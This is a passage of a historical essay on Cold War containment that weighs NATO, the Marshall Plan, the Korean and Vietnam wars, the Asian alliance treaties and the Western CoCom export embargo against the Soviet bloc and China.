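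Containment may not require partners to see the same threat. In western Europe, it was enough that partners' different fears led them to support the same alliance, NATO. Ireland and Sweden accepted Marshall aid but stayed out of NATO, so the aid evidently did not secure their agreement on defence.

The countries that did join argued for the next forty years over money, strategy and how tightly to restrict trade with the Soviet bloc. Many American senators thought the Europeans, once they were rich again, should pay for more of their own defence. In 1971 Senator Mike Mansfield proposed halving American troops in Europe, but the Senate rejected the proposal.

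French President Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would sacrifice its own cities to save European ones, and he didn't want an American general commanding French forces. In 1966 he withdrew them from NATO's integrated command and told allied troops and headquarters to leave France. But France remained a party to the treaty and kept soldiers in West Germany rather than becoming neutral. NATO could survive without a single commander over all its members' forces because France's own interest in stopping a Soviet army in Germany did not depend on who was in command.

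### What Stalin wanted

The result in western Europe was denial, the highest grade of success, because the Soviet Union never gained control of the Ruhr, Britain or any other major western industrial region. Historians disagree about how much containment contributed to this. Some hold that the Soviet Union never intended to attack, in which case NATO may not have been needed to prevent an attack.

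The archives partly support this view. Leffler concludes that Kennan was right that the Kremlin did not plan to take western Europe by force. Soviet records show that Stalin, after a war with Germany that killed 27 million Soviet people, expected Germany to recover and feared that it would one day join the western powers against him. He returned to the subject repeatedly. Kennan knew of this fear but treated it as neurotic, so he gave little thought to how Moscow would see western plans for Germany.

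Stalin was cautious, but he wanted more than he had. Miller, drawing on historians who have used East German Communist archives, reports that Stalin met German Communist leaders on 4 June 1945 and told them how he expected to win the whole country. He would establish Soviet dominance in the eastern zone and undermine the British position in the British zone. The Americans would leave after a year or two, and nothing would then prevent a united Germany within the Soviet orbit. In March 1948 he told some of the same leaders that "perhaps we can kick them out" of Berlin. Stalin was speaking to followers who needed encouragement, and he may have sounded more confident than he was. Even so, the political plan he described depended on an American withdrawal.

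If this is right, the vital interest was real, because Moscow could have gained the Ruhr without fighting. Economic recovery and a clear sign that the Americans would stay mattered more than an army large enough to defeat a Soviet invasion. Western agreement rested partly on an exaggerated fear of invasion, so a shared perception of threat can apparently sustain cooperation for decades even if it is partly wrong. The mistake may still lead partners to buy the wrong things, such as more divisions than they need.

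But Stalin may have had no plan to attack because he expected strong resistance, and the archives cannot show what he would have planned against a western Europe without American troops. Later military documents are ambiguous. A Czechoslovak war plan from 1964 called for Warsaw Pact forces to reach Lyon in about nine days, but it assumed that NATO had attacked first.

### Whether the money mattered more than the arms

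Economic recovery probably did more than military power to keep Communists out of government in the late 1940s. Most of NATO's forces did not yet exist when the Communists lost the Italian election of April 1948, but Marshall Plan aid had barely begun to arrive either. The Congressional Research Service reports an estimate that Communist strength in western Europe fell by almost a third between 1946 and 1951, though changes in electoral laws contributed to the decline.

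The Marshall Plan's contribution to the recovery is less clear. The American Interest (2018) reports that industrial production in the participating countries rose by 64% between 1947 and the end of 1951, whereas the Congressional Research Service gives 55%. Neither figure shows what would have happened without the aid. Critics such as the economic historian Alan Milward argue that European economies were already recovering and that the aid was too small to have made much difference. Niall Ferguson, another economic historian, thinks western Europe could have managed without it. A 1989 statistical study found only a weak positive link between the aid a country received, relative to its economy, and the growth of its output and exports.

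These are good reasons to doubt that the plan rescued Europe on its own, but aid equal to a small share of national product can still matter if it pays for something scarce. European governments needed dollars to buy American food, fuel and machinery, and they could not print them. Recovery was also uneven. By 1947 industrial production had returned to its pre-war level in many countries, but not in Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy or the Netherlands. Most of these countries lie on or near the Rhine, where Kennan thought recovery mattered most.

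Kennan thought that four-fifths of the plan's psychological benefit came before the first supplies arrived. He had helped to design the plan, and morale can't really be measured in fractions, but if he was even roughly right, an announcement backed by a credible payer produced much of the effect, and comparing the sums spent with economic output will understate it. For the second condition, this means that an instrument's suitability can matter more than its size. Aid also had limits. The journalist Theodore White wrote in 1953 that it had done little to reduce Communist loyalty among poor workers, and in 1976 the Italian Communist party won about a third of the vote. Containment could succeed even if Communism survived in western Europe, as long as it didn't give Moscow control of the region's industry.

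### Whether the Soviet system failed by itself

Another objection is that the Cold War ended because the Soviet system was bound to fail. Kegley, a political scientist, calls the belief that the West forced the Soviet Union to give in by outspending it a new myth about containment. He points out that research has not established how much NATO or nuclear deterrence contributed to the Soviet collapse, and he prefers Kennan's argument that the regime's isolation had already doomed it. On this view, the three conditions may explain why western Europe stayed free of Soviet control, but they do little to explain why the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

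Kegley is right that the collapse does not by itself prove that the arms build-up worked. But his own explanation is no easier to test, and "bound to fail" is too strong. In 1956 and 1968 Soviet leaders sent tanks into Hungary and Czechoslovakia to keep Communist governments in power. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev chose not to, and a different leader might have held on for years, doing terrible harm. The arms race may have affected such choices by making the existing system harder to afford, but low productivity and falling oil prices did that too, and their effects are very hard to separate.

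The Soviet Union's internal decay also raises the question of whether taking the Ruhr, which containment was supposed to prevent, would have made it much stronger. It controlled the industry of East Germany and Czechoslovakia for forty years, and this did not save it. Central planning might eventually have ruined the Ruhr as well. But Kennan worried about the first few years after a takeover, and the planned economy had recently built the tanks that drove the German army back to Berlin.

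## Korea, Vietnam and the rest of East Asia

The United States fought two large wars to contain Communism, in Korea and Vietnam, both outside the line that its secretary of state had promised to defend. Japan, which American planners thought vital, was never attacked. They had been ready to lose Taiwan, but it survived under the protection of the American navy. These cases differed on all three conditions and had different results, so the common verdict that containment worked in Europe and failed in Asia is too simple.

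### Japan and the line of January 1950

Japan was the only Asian country among Kennan's five industrial centres, and by the summer of 1947 he opposed disarming it completely. In a June 1949 paper quoted by Izumikawa (2020), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff called Japan "of high strategic importance" for its location, manpower and industry. They valued South Korea much less. In September 1947 they saw little strategic interest in keeping troops there, and the troops had left by July 1949. That December the National Security Council judged that Taiwan, where the Chinese Nationalists had fled after losing the civil war, did not justify overt military action.

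Secretary of State Dean Acheson made this ranking public on 12 January 1950. In his *Speech on the Far East* (Acheson, 1950), he traced a "defensive perimeter" from the Aleutian Islands off Alaska through Japan and the Ryukyus to the Philippines. Despite its name, the perimeter was closer to strongpoint defence, because it included only islands that a navy and an air force could hold and left out the Asian mainland. He said that people attacked elsewhere would have to resist alone at first and then rely on the United Nations. He also warned against becoming obsessed with military threats. Many Asian governments were new, poor and not yet accepted by their own people, and he thought armies could not stop subversion in such places.

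Japan's leaders wanted American protection. In May 1950 the prime minister, Shigeru Yoshida, secretly told Washington that his government would ask for American bases to stay after the occupation if the Americans found it awkward to ask. The two countries signed a security treaty in September 1951. It did not clearly oblige the United States to defend Japan, and it let American forces put down disturbances inside the country. The opposition called it unequal. But Japanese officials knew how much Washington valued Japan, and by Izumikawa's account they found it unthinkable that the Americans would fail to respond to an attack on a country full of American troops.

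The United States kept Japan out of Soviet hands at far lower cost than the war in Korea or Vietnam. All three conditions held, although Yoshida's advisers seem to have worried at least as much about an abrupt American departure as about a Soviet landing.

### Korea and Taiwan

Japan ruled Korea until 1945, when Soviet troops occupied the country north of the 38th parallel and American troops occupied the south. Each power left a government that claimed the whole peninsula. On 25 June 1950 the northern army invaded and took most of the South within weeks. Truman sent American forces almost at once, although South Korea's industry had not grown since January.

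Hemmer and Katzenstein, in *Why is There No NATO in Asia?* (2002), report that Acheson supported intervention in Korea mainly to show the new European allies that American promises could be trusted. South Korea was not a vital interest if judged by the reasons American officials gave before the crisis. But that test is weak here, because officials had asked what Korea was worth as a base and had given much less thought to what governments in Europe and Japan would conclude if an invading army took it.

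*Dean Acheson's Press Club Speech Reexamined* (Matray, 2002) recounts how critics quickly blamed the speech for inviting the attack, a charge that is hard to prove. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, South Korea's absence from the perimeter drew little comment until the invasion, and the withdrawal of American troops the year before was a plainer signal. Acheson had also described fairly accurately what then happened. The South Koreans fought first, and the Security Council was able to call on other countries to help them because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings.

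In mid-September 1950 American troops landed behind the North Korean lines at Inchon, and by the end of the month they had recovered most of the South. Restoring the border at the 38th parallel had taken about three months. Truman then moved from containment to rollback by letting General Douglas MacArthur advance into the North to unite the country by force. China had warned that it would intervene if the Americans crossed the parallel. Its armies entered Korea in October, drove the United Nations forces out of the North and captured Seoul in January 1951. By the middle of that year the front had settled close to where the war began, and it stayed there until the armistice of July 1953. Most of the American deaths came after the decision to advance into the North.

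The American army, its allies and the terrain were much the same in November as in September. The main difference was that the advance had brought a hostile army toward the Chinese border, where China had a vital interest. Whether means are sufficient depends on how hard the other side will fight, and it will usually fight harder to keep what it has than to take something new. Truman drew roughly this lesson and dismissed MacArthur, who wanted to extend the war to China. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* summarises the policy Acheson defended in an April 1951 speech, which was neither to appease the aggressor by leaving nor to widen the war in Asia.

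Fifteen other countries joined the United States in sending combat troops to Korea, though the Americans and South Koreans did most of the fighting. By 1953, the war had kept the communists from taking South Korea, but with terrible losses. South Korea remained a dictatorship for most of the next 34 years, and nobody had planned its later wealth.

Defending Taiwan took far fewer resources. Two days after the invasion of South Korea, Truman ordered the Seventh Fleet into the strait between Taiwan and the Chinese mainland. The Chinese Communists had a huge army but no navy that could carry it across a hundred miles of water against American ships, so a few warships did a job that would have taken many divisions on land. In December 1954 the United States also signed a defence treaty with Taiwan. China shelled Nationalist-held islands near its coast and took some small ones, but never tried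 to invade Taiwan itself. American officials still saw only modest industrial value in Taiwan, but a state can reasonably defend an interest of modest value if doing so takes few resources. Lippmann's rule allows for this, unlike a list of vital regions.

### Vietnam

France had ruled Vietnam as a colony and lost a war there in 1954 to a Communist-led independence movement. An international conference at Geneva divided the country, pending elections that never took place, and the United States replaced France as the protector of an anti-Communist government in the South. South Vietnam had very little industrial importance, so the case for defending it depended on what might happen elsewhere if it fell.

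In April 1954 Eisenhower compared the countries of Southeast Asia to a row of dominoes, in which the first to fall would bring down the rest. In a talk published as Carnegie Council's *Powerplay* (2016), the political scientist Victor Cha says that this idea had little place in American strategy in 1949 and took hold after the invasion of South Korea. It implied that a threat to a place of little value also threatened places of great value.

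The strongest version of the argument concerned Japan. Gray quotes National Security Council papers which held that the loss of Southeast Asia, especially Malaya and Indonesia, could push Japan toward an accommodation with Communism. Japan had traded heavily with China before the Second World War, and US officials wanted it to find markets and raw materials elsewhere. The argument was reasonable in the early 1950s, because it tied Vietnam to one of Kennan's five centres through an economic link that could be checked. It was much weaker by 1965, when Japan's economy was growing very fast and the United States was its largest export market.

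By March 1965 officials were giving a different reason. In a private memorandum that month, John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence, assigned 70% of the American aim to avoiding a humiliating defeat that would damage the country's reputation as a guarantor, 20% to keeping the territory out of Chinese hands, and 10% to giving the South Vietnamese a better life. A country has a real interest in its reputation, but that interest grows with each promise made to protect it, so a government that reasons this way can turn any place into a vital interest by sending troops there.

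According to Gaddis's Hoover Institution essay, President Johnson believed that the United States could expand its effort as needed and that a small adversary could not. By the end of 1968 the United States had over half a million troops in Vietnam, and they seldom lost a large battle. But North Vietnam, supplied by the Soviet Union and China, kept replacing its losses. The government in Saigon never won enough loyalty to survive without American help. Its own generals had overthrown and killed its first president in November 1963, and a series of coups followed. Acheson had said in 1950 that armies could not cure this kind of weakness.

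The United States withdrew its last combat troops in 1973 under an agreement with North Vietnam, which conquered the South in April 1975. Containment delayed the South's fall by roughly a decade, if it would otherwise have collapsed in 1965, as many American officials feared at the time.

The spending figures in the comparison below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (2010). They exclude veterans' benefits, interest on war debt and aid to allies. The two wars' costs were calculated using different methods, so small differences between them are not meaningful. The totals for deaths on all sides are rough estimates, and historians disagree about them.

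| | Korea | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| American military deaths | about 36,600 | about 58,200 |
| Deaths on all sides, including civilians | perhaps 2 to 3 million | perhaps 1 to 3 million in Vietnam alone |
| American military cost at the time | $30 billion | $111 billion |
| The same in 2011 prices | $341 billion | $738 billion |
| Share of American GDP in the costliest year | 4.2% (1952) | 2.3% (1968) |
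| Outcome | Border restored close to the old line | North took the South in 1975 |

Relative to the size of the American economy, the Vietnam War at its peak cost only a little over half as much as the Korean War. The United States could afford it and, judged by total resources alone, should have succeeded. But it had no way to create a South Vietnamese state that people would defend, and it eventually lost public support for a war whose purpose few Americans could connect with their own safety.

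Most American allies stayed out of the Vietnam War. Britain and France sent no troops, and de Gaulle publicly called for a neutral Vietnam. Australia, New Zealand, Thailand and the Philippines sent contingents, but South Korea sent by far the largest, about 50,000 soldiers at its peak. South Korea feared Communism, but the United States also paid for much of the deployment and helped to modernise the South Korean army in return.

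### SEATO and the missing Asian alliance

The United States had an alliance for the region on paper, the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO), which it founded in September 1954 with Australia, Britain, France, New Zealand, Pakistan, the Philippines and Thailand. Only the last two were in Southeast Asia. South Korea and Taiwan, the states most exposed to a Chinese attack across a border or a strait, were not members.

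SEATO's members promised one another much less than NATO's did. Under Article IV of their treaty, each member agreed that an attack would endanger its own peace and safety, and that it would respond in its own way. SEATO had no unified command and no forces of its own. Hemmer and Katzenstein report that State Department officials tried to avoid the acronym because it invited comparison with NATO. In 1962 Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Thailand that the American commitment to it did not depend on the agreement of the other members. He reassured Thailand, but he also conceded that the members might never agree to act together.

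The Johnson administration cited the SEATO treaty as a ground for fighting in Vietnam, but the organisation itself never fought there. Pakistan left in the early 1970s after its allies failed to help it against India, though the Americans had never meant SEATO to address that danger. By then France had long stopped taking part in military activities. The remaining members closed the organisation in 1977.

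The commitments that lasted were treaties with individual countries. The United States signed treaties with Japan in 1951, South Korea in 1953 and Taiwan in 1954, and had another with the Philippines. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, compared the partners to spokes on a wheel, with Washington as the hub. Scholars have debated for decades why no Asian NATO replaced these treaties.

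Hemmer and Katzenstein stress collective identity. American officials saw western Europeans as part of their own civilisation, soon to be strong again and entitled to a share in decisions. They saw Asians as alien and often as inferior. There is plenty of evidence for this attitude. Acheson visited Europe at least eleven times as secretary of state but never visited East Asia. One State Department memorandum warned that a purely Western pact in Asia would imply that Americans regarded Asians as inferiors, and added that this was "indeed our attitude".

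They also have a good argument that the difference didn't arise because Europe faced a possible Soviet invasion while Asian governments mostly faced internal revolts. The Marshall Plan dealt with Europeans jointly when Washington's main fear there was internal subversion. When an army crossed a border in Asia in 1950, the United States responded by strengthening the joint command in Europe.

Cha's *Powerplay* (2009) argues that the United States used the bilateral treaties to control its partners. Chiang Kai-shek in Taiwan and Syngman Rhee in South Korea were fierce anti-Communists who wanted to reunify their countries by force, and either might have dragged the United States into a war with China. A great power would normally keep its distance from such partners, but American leaders feared that if one country fell to communism, others would follow. They therefore tied each partner closely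 to Washington so that they could adjust its aid according to its behaviour, which would have been much harder in a multilateral alliance. In his Carnegie Council talk, Cha cites archival evidence that Eisenhower held up a shipment of aircraft until Chiang promised to stop funding guerrillas in Burma.

Izumikawa objects that both accounts assume a preference that Washington did not have. Official policy under Truman in 1952, and more firmly under Eisenhower in December 1954, was to work toward a joint defence pact of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Philippines. The aim was to save money by having allies defend one another. Japanese negotiators had already turned down the idea in February 1951, and in 1954 a senior Japanese diplomat said that the country's constitution prohibited sending troops abroad. In 1955 Japan's foreign minister offered to help defend places such as Guam if American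 troops eventually left Japan, but his officials explained that Japan would not protect even American ships near Korea or Taiwan. When Eisenhower asked South Korea's president, Rhee, in July 1954 to restore normal relations with Japan, Rhee refused, which angered Eisenhower. South Korea and Japan did not restore normal relations until 1965.

Izumikawa calls the mechanism a negative connection. The more security a country got from the United States, the less incentive it had to build ties with its neighbours. On this account, the hub-and-spokes system was an unintended result of what the allies wanted.

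Acharya (2005), in *Why Is There No NATO in Asia?*, also finds the cause within the region, but credits a norm against collective defence that Asian leaders developed in their early postwar meetings. This norm may help explain why India and Indonesia stayed out of SEATO. It doesn't explain the choices of the closest American allies well, since South Korea left its army under American command and Japan hosted large American bases.

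Izumikawa is convincing about Japan, and his documents make it hard to believe that Washington rejected an Asian pact on principle. But officials can put a goal in a policy paper without working hard to achieve it. The United States pressed France very hard to accept West Germany as an ally, and Hemmer and Katzenstein point out that it never pressed Japan's neighbours nearly as hard. Cha's account works best for Taiwan and South Korea, where American officials clearly worried about being dragged into a war. Izumikawa acknowledges that they had the same worry about a joint pact. Prejudice probably made officials more willing to give up when the Asian pact proved difficult. It cannot be the full explanation, because the United States also joined multilateral pacts with Latin American countries in those years. *Historical Antecedents and Post–World War II Regionalism in the Americas* (2020)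 identifies these pacts as a puzzle for the identity explanation and for its main rivals.

### How far leverage can replace agreement

The Asian partners disagreed about the threat. Rhee feared Japan as well as North Korea, Chiang wanted to recover the mainland, and Yoshida wanted to rebuild the Japanese economy and stay out of foreign wars. Australia and New Zealand, which signed a separate treaty with the United States in 1951, still feared Japan. The United States nevertheless got much of what it wanted by dealing with each partner separately.

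Suppose that doing what Washington asks costs a partner C, and that refusing would lose it American support worth B with probability q. Then the partner has reason to comply if

qB > C

The support must be worth a lot to the partner, and the partner must believe that it could really lose it.

Rhee wanted to continue the Korean War, and in June 1953 he released about 27,000 prisoners to try to wreck the armistice talks. Washington then raised B by offering him a defence treaty and a large amount of aid, and in return he agreed not to obstruct the armistice. Chiang similarly agreed, in notes exchanged when he signed his own treaty, not to use force against the mainland without American consent. South Korea and Taiwan both later gave up nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure. South Korean leaders sent troops to Vietnam partly because they feared that the United States would otherwise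 move its own soldiers there from Korea. For them q was high because they had seen the Americans leave once before.

It was much lower for Japan. Yoshida knew that the United States would fight for Japan whatever he did about regional defence, so he could grant the bases Washington needed most and refuse the rest. The difficulty was extreme in South Vietnam. Its government depended on the United States for survival, so B could hardly have been larger. But American presidents had told the world that its fall would bring down other countries, so its leaders could reasonably doubt that Washington would abandon them for failing to carry out reforms. Washington likewise had little hold over Britain on Vietnam, since it wasn't going to leave NATO over a British prime minister's refusal to send a battalion.

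A containing power therefore has the least leverage over the partners it most needs, or has publicly said it cannot lose. Bilateral pressure works best on a partner that needs a lot from the containing power and isn't sure of getting it. Such pressure also has a narrower effect than agreement would, because the partner does what the containing power asks and pays for but has no reason of its own to do more. It gave South Korea and Japan very little reason to cooperate with each other.

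### Whether Vietnam bought time

Singapore's prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, later argued that the Americans had not fought in vain. In 1965 Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore and the Philippines were weak, and Communists were gaining ground in Indonesia. By 1975 these five countries had growing economies and more capable governments, and they had settled some of their quarrels. They had founded the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in 1967. On this view, the war delayed South Vietnam's fall until the countries beyond Laos and Cambodia were strong enough to avoid the same fate.

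Lee's opinion deserves some weight because he governed one of the supposed dominoes. American military orders also helped the economies of Singapore and Thailand. But the other countries' survival in 1975 fits two explanations equally well. Either the war gave them time to become strong, or they would not have fallen even without it.

Indonesia is the best test, because it was by far the largest country in the region and its Communist party claimed about three million members. In October 1965, after a failed coup by junior officers, the Indonesian army and its civilian allies began to destroy the party, killing perhaps half a million people and possibly many more. American combat troops had been in Vietnam for about seven months, and their presence may have encouraged some generals. But the struggle between the army and the Communists was much older, and the generals were fighting for their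 own lives and power. Malaya is an even clearer case, because the British and Malayan governments had beaten a Communist revolt there by 1960, before any American combat unit arrived in Vietnam.

By the spring of 1966 Indonesia's Communist Party was no longer a threat, and more than four-fifths of the Americans who died in Vietnam died after that year. Even if the first American troops helped Indonesia's generals resist the party, that would be a poor reason for the seven years of fighting that followed.

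The argument is strongest for Thailand, which had its own Communist insurgency and shared long borders with Laos and Cambodia. A collapse in Saigon in 1965 might well have frightened Thai leaders. But they might also have sought help against a stronger Vietnam, as Walt's theory predicts and as they did after 1975. The United States could have given them aid and a firm promise for a small part of what it spent in Vietnam. The war also spread into Laos and Cambodia, and the fighting in Cambodia helped the Khmer Rouge take power there, so a policy meant to stop the spread of communism probably helped it spread to at least one country.

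### The quarrel between China and the Soviet Union

The domino argument depended on the mistaken assumption that every Communist victory strengthened a single bloc. American officials had earlier recognized that China and the Soviet Union might be divided. In 1949 the National Security Council wanted above all to prevent China from becoming an extension of Soviet power, and Gray describes its plan to use trade with Japan and the West to encourage friction between Moscow and Beijing. Acheson also argued in a January 1950 speech that the Soviet Union was detaching China's northern provinces, that the Chinese would come to hate it for this, and that the United States must not draw that anger onto itself through some foolish adventure.

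He was wrong about the timing, since China and the Soviet Union signed an alliance the next month. Then the Korean War, above all the advance toward the Chinese border, led American and Chinese soldiers to fight each other for almost three years. Washington imposed a stricter embargo on China than on the Soviet Union and, in public at least, treated the two as one enemy.

The friction developed anyway. Stalin urged China to lower the growth target in its first five-year plan from 20 to 15 per cent because he worried about what its projects would cost the Soviet Union. His government delayed deliveries of military equipment and blocked Soviet help for several factories. After his death the two parties fell out over doctrine, how much risk to run with the United States, and Soviet help with an atomic bomb. On 16 July 1960 Moscow withdrew all its advisers and technicians. The Soviet share of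 Chinese trade fell from 54.8 per cent in 1952 to about 1 per cent in 1970. By then the two armies had fought on their border, and the Soviet Union was moving dozens of divisions to face China.

American pressure may have helped cause the Sino-Soviet split by forcing China to depend on a Soviet partner that treated it badly. Dulles sometimes reasoned this way. But the worst of the split came after America's allies had relaxed their trade restrictions on China, and the disputes over doctrine and status had little to do with trade. The split tied down more Soviet troops than any Asian alliance did, and it gave Richard Nixon the chance to improve relations with both governments in 1972.

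The United States was slow to take account of the Sino-Soviet split in its Vietnam policy. Johnson sent combat troops five years after the Soviet advisers had left China, when a Communist victory in one country no longer clearly strengthened a common enemy. The split also made the war harder to win, because China and the Soviet Union competed to show their support for revolution and both helped North Vietnam.

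After 1975 the region's Communist states fought one another. Vietnam signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in November 1978 and invaded Communist Cambodia the next month, and in February 1979 China attacked Vietnam. Thailand, which had been expected under the domino theory to fall next, helped China supply the Cambodian resistance. China cut off its support for the Thai Communists, whose insurgency collapsed within a few years.

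## The Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc and China

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies limited what their companies could sell to Communist countries, mainly to keep Soviet weapons less advanced than their own. NATO relied on better equipment to make up for its smaller armies. The embargo held best for weapons and goods with an obvious military use, which the allies largely agreed to withhold. They argued for decades about wider trade.

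### How CoCom worked

The allies coordinated their restrictions through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris. By the end it had seventeen members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. No treaty bound them. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), which compares CoCom with current American controls on China, describes the arrangement as a gentlemen's agreement. The informality suited governments that did not want to discriminate openly against Soviet trade.

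CoCom kept lists of weapons, nuclear materials and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The dual-use list caused most of the problems, since a computer that runs a payroll may also help to design a missile. Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that in the early years this list even included typewriters.

A member that wanted to sell a listed item needed all the others to approve an exception, so each had a veto. Marks writes in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* that the United States used its veto most often. Adding an item to the lists also required everyone's consent, which made the controls as hard to widen as they were to loosen for a particular sale.

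CoCom had no inspectors and no power to punish a government that ignored its rules, so the members had to enforce them themselves. Each government licensed its own exporters and judged whether their applications were truthful. Only the United States tried to control what happened to its goods after a foreign buyer resold them. *Assessing Multilateral Export Controls*, a chapter of a 1987 National Academies study of American export controls, reports that CoCom's Paris office lacked adequate staff, space and equipment.

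During the détente of the 1970s, members requested thousands of exceptions to the embargo a year. As Washington asked for more exceptions, its partners did too. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

### Strategic embargo and economic warfare

In his 1992 book *Economic Containment*, Mastanduno distinguished a strategic embargo, which withholds only the goods that would noticeably improve a rival's weapons, from economic warfare, which tries to weaken the whole economy that pays for those weapons.

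The case for economic warfare is that resources can move between uses. If Western drilling equipment lets the Soviet Union pump the same oil with fewer engineers, the engineers it no longer needs can build tanks. This is true, but it applies equally to grain and shoes, so it doesn't help decide which exports to allow. It also leaves out what the seller gains. Western European governments generally thought that trade was good for their own economies and might make Moscow easier to get along with.

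Lind and Mastanduno argue that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s because its members had agreed on a narrow embargo. American officials returned to economic warfare when their fear of Communist power rose, as it did after the invasions of South Korea in 1950 and Afghanistan in 1979. Their partners' fear usually rose less or subsided sooner.

### The China differential

In 1949 President Truman's advisers recommended only limited controls on trade with China. According to Gray, they believed that Britain's support was essential but probably unobtainable, and that severe restrictions might strengthen the Communists at home, make Japan more dependent on the United States and push China toward Moscow.

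The Korean War overrode these objections. The United States imposed a complete embargo on China in December 1950, and in January 1952 CoCom's members made their controls on China stricter than those on the Soviet Union, a gap that became known as the China differential. A sister committee, ChinCom, began to administer it later that year, and an American law made aid conditional on compliance with American embargoes. Non-Communist countries' share of China's trade fell from 71% in 1950 to 26% in 1954.

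The differential was weak because a European company could legally sell the Soviet bloc a machine that it could not sell to China, and the Soviet bloc could then send it on to China. Japanese companies found this route harder to use, so the policy also treated the partners unequally.

After the Korean armistice of 1953, the allies' fear of China subsided at different rates. A 1956 American intelligence estimate found that Japan and the European allies opposed keeping stricter controls on China than on the Soviet bloc, while South Korea, Taiwan, South Vietnam and the Philippines supported it. The supporters felt more exposed to China but had little advanced machinery to withhold, so the policy depended on Japan and the European allies.

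Britain, which also had Hong Kong and its investments in China to consider, was the first to relax its controls on China to the level applied to the Soviet bloc. Foreign Secretary Selwyn Lloyd announced the change in the House of Commons on 30 May 1957, after talks among CoCom members had failed. Most other members, including Japan, followed within months. These countries kept CoCom's main lists, and China still could not openly buy weapons from them.

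Two weeks after Lloyd's announcement, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff expressed "grave concern" that the allies were treating collective security as a commercial question. They also said the differential was meant to slow China's industrial growth. The allies had stopped supporting this kind of economic warfare once the fighting in Korea was over. The United States kept its own embargo until 1971, while Japan and western Europe sold China much of what it wanted.

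### The Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s, western European companies won contracts to supply equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to western Europe. Their governments wanted the gas and, in a recession, the jobs. The Reagan administration feared that the pipeline would earn the Soviet Union foreign currency and make western Europe dependent on Soviet gas. But CoCom's embargo lists did not cover the equipment, and the European governments refused to add it.

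Poland's Communist government declared martial law in December 1981, and Reagan responded by barring American companies from supplying the pipeline. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. A British turbine maker with a signed contract now faced American penalties if it delivered.

European leaders were furious. Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest ally among them, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend", and the French foreign minister accused the United States of declaring economic warfare on its allies. They could also point out that Reagan had ended an embargo on American grain the year before, so he was asking Europeans to give up sales while American farmers kept theirs. European governments told their companies to ignore the ban and fulfil their contracts. Reagan lifted it on 13 November,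 and gas from the pipeline reached western Europe in 1984.

The ban also hurt American companies. *Business Costs and Business Policy for Export Controls* (1987), which used the dispute as its main example, found that their measurable costs far exceeded official estimates. Its evidence came from interviews with business people and officials, and the business people had some reason to emphasise their losses.

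### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Unlike the pipeline ban, the Toshiba–Kongsberg case concerned goods that every member had agreed to withhold. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, sold computer-controlled milling machines that ended up in a Leningrad shipyard. Kongsberg, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the controls. The machines could cut large propellers very precisely, which helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines that were harder for NATO to track.

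Galeev and Sastry report that Japan's trade ministry recorded the machines as older models not on CoCom's lists, while Norway's recorded its part of the order as spare parts for a civilian plant. Nobody smuggled the equipment through a third country, and the suppliers kept updating the software at the Soviet site until 1984.

Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling the Soviets similar machines. The French government later defended those sales, saying that the machines were only slightly above the limit and that CoCom did not work very well anyway.

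American intelligence analysts noticed the new propellers in 1987. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with hammers on the steps of the Capitol. A 1988 law barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from selling anything in the United States for three years, and barred the whole Toshiba group from American government contracts for the same period. Galeev and Sastry know of no other CoCom evasion that provoked a strong American response, and they attribute part of the severity in this case to American resentment of Japanese competition.

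Marks reports an estimate that the United States might have to spend as much as $8 billion on new ways to track the quieter submarines. The machines were probably responsible for only part of that, because Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived, and John Walker, a Soviet spy in the US Navy, had shown Moscow how easily its submarines could be followed. But even a small part of $8 billion would far exceed the profit on a few machine tools.

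A government can share its allies' fear of an adversary and still fail to make its companies act on it. Norway bordered the Soviet Union near the base of the Soviet Northern Fleet and had joined NATO because it feared a Soviet attack, yet a Norwegian state-owned company helped make Soviet submarines harder to find.

### Lind and Mastanduno's lessons

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from this history, all of them discouraging for present American policy toward China.

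The list of banned goods tends to grow, which makes it harder to enforce and gives partners more reason to defect. It grows partly because civilian technology can usually help an army. In 1976 a Pentagon panel led by Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments advised the government to control the know-how for designing and making products, not just the products. The Pentagon then listed fifteen broad areas of critical technology, and in the 1980s it insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Presidents also used export controls to punish Soviet behaviour that had little to do with technology, such as the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky. Politicians also blamed officials for whatever got through. Western equipment in a truck factory had seemed harmless, but it became a scandal when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in trucks made there.

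There is good evidence that the lists grew after 1950 and after 1979, but they did not grow steadily. The members abolished the China differential in 1957, kept to a fairly narrow embargo in the 1960s and cut the lists again from 1990. The United States pressed for additions more consistently than the lists grew.

Their second lesson is that the Soviet Union obtained much of the banned technology anyway. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, set up a directorate to acquire it in 1963 and had about a thousand agents working on this by the early 1980s. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained some 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. On this view, the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because it could not use what it acquired. A factory manager who stopped production to install a new process risked missing his quota,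 and no competitor threatened him if he kept the old one.

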